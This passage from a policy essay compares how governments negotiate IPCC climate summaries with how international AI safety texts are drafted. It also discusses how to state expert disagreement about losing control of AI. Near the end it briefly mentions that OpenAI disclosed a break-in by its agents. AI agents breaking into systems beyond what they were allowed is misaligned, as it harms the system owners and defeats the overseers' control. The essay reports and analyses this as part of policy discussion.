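Governments agreed on the 1995 sentence at a meeting in Madrid that November. John Houghton, a meteorologist who co-chaired the meeting, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that it included 177 government delegates from 96 countries, 28 scientists and 14 representatives of non-governmental organisations. One of these organisations was the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby whose representatives worked closely with the delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

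The scientists wrote in their draft that studies of where and when temperatures had changed provided "more convincing evidence" for a human effect. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "some preliminary evidence", because the draft of the underlying chapter used the word "preliminary". After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence". It also agreed to add a footnote recording the two countries' dissent, but they later asked the IPCC to remove it.

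Delegates spent well over an hour on the sentence about human influence. They debated whether to refer to the balance, weight or preponderance of evidence, whether it suggested, indicated or pointed to a human influence, and whether that influence was appreciable, detectable, measurable or discernible. At a very late stage, the British delegate proposed replacing "appreciable" with "discernible", and the room applauded. The meeting finished at 12:20 a.m., ten minutes before the conference centre was due to close.

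In *Madrid 1995*, the historian Spencer Weart tells the story a little differently, with the British delegate mentioning the word to Bert Bolin, the chair of the IPCC, who then proposes it. Weart also describes "balance of evidence" as a concession to the Saudis, whereas in Houghton's version the phrase was in the draft from the start and the Saudis attacked it as far too strong. So it is unclear how much Saudi Arabia weakened the sentence. Houghton thought the final text was better than the draft, but he was judging a meeting he had chaired.

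The word "discernible" in the IPCC's 1995 sentence about human influence on the climate was chosen partly because it was late and people were exhausted. Nobody had asked the authors to vote on whether the influence was discernible or merely detectable, so we can infer very little about what they believed from the choice of word. The sentence as a whole is more informative. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, note that three quarters of the paragraph around it consisted of caveats, but that the sentence still marked the first time the IPCC had agreed that humans were probably affecting the climate.

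### The dispute over Chapter 8

The sentence summarised Chapter 8 of the long report. Several countries had criticised the chapter in Madrid, and Kenya's delegate wanted to drop it. The chair sent the critics to work on it with the authors for most of a day. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist in that group, sat next to the Kenyan delegate, who was hostile at first but gradually came to follow the argument. Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition, sent nobody to the group.

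When the Saudis objected to the revised text as well, the lead author, Ben Santer, asked why none of them had attended. The head of the Saudi delegation answered that the delegation was small. The Kenyan delegate then said that he had attended even though he was his country's only delegate, and that he no longer had any objection. Schneider thought this stopped the opposition from spreading.

Santer edited the chapter again after the meeting. Among other changes, he removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the authors had deleted expressions of doubt after governments had accepted the text. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz had not attended the meetings or contacted Santer.

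The accusation was mostly unfair. Edwards and Schneider report that Houghton had authorised the changes, that the US government's review had called for the authors to revise the chapter after Madrid, and that no member country ever backed Seitz. But they found that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance, so the charge of breaking the rules was not completely implausible. An editorial in *Nature* rejected the lobby's analysis as generally false but conceded that the edits might have caused a subtle shift in favour of the report's conclusions.

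Schneider was hardly neutral, since he had helped revise the chapter and had signed Santer's reply to Seitz. That makes his admission that the rules had a gap more credible. Today the IPCC allows only minor corrections after acceptance, plus any changes needed to match the approved summary, and it must list those changes in writing.

### When governments made the sentence stronger

In 2021 about 300 delegates met online for 11 days to approve the next summary on the physical science. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) records their debate over the same claim. The draft read "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg wanted to add that humans had "unequivocally" caused the warming, and the UK, France, Jamaica and several others agreed, but Saudi Arabia, China and India did not.

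The authors returned with the wording "it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the climate system". Delegates then replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", where human influence was beyond doubt. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India argued that the level of confidence differed among the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the session's co-chair, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. After more discussion, Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence with a small editorial change.

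The approved sentence was more emphatic and more precise than the draft, so negotiation does not always weaken the science. But the gain was partly rhetorical, because the draft had already presented human influence as a fact with no qualifier.

### What approval is evidence of

The authors can defend an approved sentence from the literature, and no government, or almost none, is willing to block it. Unlike a poll, the summary doesn't show how many authors wanted different wording, so readers can't tell if, for example, 60% wanted a stronger sentence and 10% a weaker one.

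A country's failure to object can still be strong evidence, depending on the country. Saudi Arabia sells oil and had fought over this claim since 1995. If the science had been weak, its delegates would very probably have held out, so their consent has a high likelihood ratio. Consent from a small island state that fears rising seas is much weaker evidence, because it would have agreed anyway.

This argument has limits. De Pryck writes that the sessions involve some bargaining as well as a lot of arguing, so a delegation may let one sentence pass to get its way on another. We also learn hardly anything from a claim's absence from the summary, because governments may have blocked it for political reasons, or the authors may never have proposed it.

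### Do governments water down the science?

Governments sometimes influence the wording of climate reports. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes a recent case where Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line was left out. Governments also approve a report's outline, so they can steer it before anyone has written it. De Pryck adds that authors may censor themselves if they expect a sentence to cross a government's "red line".

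Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of eight summaries from 2007 and 2013–14. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. For one summary, on the impacts of climate change, they also classified each of the 886 revisions. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the approval session, in response to written comments, and mainly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 came from the session itself and were more often about relevance to policy, additional examples and emphasis.

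The exceptions were politically sensitive. In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and the summary lost three figures showing emissions by region or income group. Countries were then negotiating the Paris Agreement, and these figures could affect who had to cut emissions and by how much. Some frustrated authors said the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary by policymakers.

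Resistance doesn't always work, though. *Changing climate change* describes how, in 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The chapter's authors had heard about the opposition in advance and prepared their text for it. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. By Mach and colleagues' count, the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

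The study has two weaknesses as a defence of the IPCC. Three of its four authors had helped to write the guidance on calibrated language, so they were partly evaluating their own institution. Word counts also don't measure the strength of the wording, so Mach and colleagues could have found hundreds of helpful clarifications in a summary that had lost its most important sentence.

A better defence is that governments don't edit the long report line by line. Readers can usually look for the missing figures in the chapters or the technical summary, and several researchers have proposed publicising those parts more. Journalists and civil servants can read them, though most politicians won't.

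### Scientists can be too cautious without any help

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year.

The 2007 report is a clearer case. It projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range left out any future speed-up in the flow of ice because scientists had no reliable way to predict it, although they knew that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than their models could explain. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. The report explained the omission, but a mayor who planned a sea wall from the range alone would have prepared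 for a rise of no more than 59 cm.

Brysse and colleagues blame scientists' caution on the values of science as much as on political pressure. Scientists expect each other to be restrained, and predicting a disaster that never comes is more embarrassing than failing to predict one that does. In 1992 NASA scientists warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic. The winter was warmer than expected, the hole did not form, and newspapers accused them of crying wolf. Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic hole, told Brysse's team that IPCC scientists' own best guesses were often worse than the estimates they published.

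The evidence for a general bias is mixed. The team itself says that the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred and that later temperature projections were about right. Many of the underestimates concern ice and sea level, which may just be hard to predict. The climate researcher Alexis Berg told Science Feedback that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s, in response to a newspaper essay claiming that scientists had got climate change badly wrong.

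If the bias is real, excluding governments from the negotiations would not remove it, because the authors left out the ice flow themselves. People who draft open letters have the opposite incentive, because they want attention and a letter that errs on the side of least drama won't get much.

### Findings are not promises

IPCC summaries state what is true, while the texts that governments negotiate at the annual UN climate conferences state what those governments will do. The IPCC's authors can reject wording that the literature doesn't support, but no panel of authors has that power at the conferences. In Glasgow in 2021, for example, governments weakened a pledge to "phase out" coal power to one to "phase down" coal power.

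Governments can approve a report's summary at the IPCC and then resist the report at UN climate talks. In October 2018, they approved an IPCC summary on 1.5 °C of warming, though the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. De Pryck recounts that two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing even to "welcome" the report.

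### The counterparts in AI

People compare several texts on AI to the IPCC's work, but none combines independent authors, line-by-line government approval and a defined scale of likelihood.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the closest thing AI has to a climate conference text. Government officials negotiated it, and any participating government, including the United States and China, could have refused to endorse it. The declaration covers "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for AI systems that don't do what people want. It gives no probabilities and doesn't record who would have preferred stronger wording.

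The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which has the most in common with the IPCC's. Thirty nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 100 experts contributed. The second edition came out in February 2026, with advisers from 29 nations. Yoshua Bengio chaired both. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that the experts "collectively had full discretion" over its content. The government-nominated advisers "provided technical feedback only", according to its list of contributors.

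A government that dislikes a sentence in this report can therefore complain but can't delete it. That protects the authors from the kind of bargaining that removed the emissions figures, but it also means no government has committed itself to the findings. The authors are still not entirely independent of governments. Britain commissioned the report and provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations.

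The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is narrower. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore, and a committee that included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark turned their suggestions into a list of research priorities. The list covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and control them once they are in use. It shows that people from rival companies and countries consider the same research useful. As with the 2015 research letter, someone can agree that the research is useful and still think the danger is small.

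At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a small group of mainly Western and Chinese scientists meets for a few days and signs a joint statement. They warned in Venice in September 2024 that losing control of AI, or malicious use of it, could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". These statements are still open letters, but the signatories have at least discussed the subject face to face. However, the organisers choose the guests and have little reason to invite someone who thinks the whole subject is nonsense.

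The newest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary report that is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Governments have a say in who sits on the panel through the General Assembly, which appoints members from the Secretary-General's list, but the rules do not give governments a line-by-line vote on what the members write.

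| Text | Who writes it | Who can block a sentence | Where disagreement shows | Likelihood terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Scientists, then governments with scientists | Governments, and in practice the authors | Footnotes, minutes, ratings of agreement | Defined ranges |
| Bletchley Declaration | Government officials | Any participating government | Nowhere | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | The chair and writers | In the text | No IPCC-style ranges for loss of control |
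| Singapore Consensus | A committee, with participants' comments | The committee | Mostly nowhere | None |
| International Dialogues | The participants | Participants can refuse to sign | Nowhere | None |
| UN panel | 40 appointed experts | The panel | Up to the panel | No scale in its founding resolution |

### Two sentences about losing control

An assessment can add to a letter by describing how experts disagree. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes great disagreement among experts about how likely people were to lose control of AI within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the probability was modest but the outcome severe enough to warrant attention.

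Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton could both accept this as accurate, since it is a claim about experts and not about AI. Nobody could mistake it for agreement that the risk is high. The extinction statement leaves out the disagreement and gives no time frame. It has its own advantages, because its signatories name the outcome that people fear most and ask for its prevention to be a priority.

But the assessment does not give the number of experts in each group or define "modest". Its sentence would fit a field with three sceptics and a thousand worried researchers, or the reverse. A survey could provide the shares and an elicitation the probabilities.

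Adopting the IPCC's vocabulary would be of limited help, because it gives very different probabilities the same label. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. On the IPCC's scale, both 5% and 0.1% are "very unlikely". A minister who read that label might well be reassured, yet a 5% chance of losing at least a tenth of today's 8 billion people amounts to at least 40 million expected deaths.

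Mastrandrea and colleagues partly anticipated this. They preferred explicit probabilities to verbal terms when authors had enough information, and they encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with very large consequences. A sentence on AI that followed their advice might give the range of experts' estimates, from under 0.1% to over 50%, and add "limited evidence, low agreement". The next AI report could include such a sentence without any government's approval.

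It is harder to say whether governments should also approve such a sentence. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. The second AI report was only five months old when OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, so a text that needed years of negotiation would be out of date before anyone approved it. The US and Chinese governments could also veto findings about their own companies. But if both accepted a sentence about losing control of AI, neither could easily dismiss it later as alarmist, though the quarrel over "welcoming" the 1.5 °C report suggests that they might still try.
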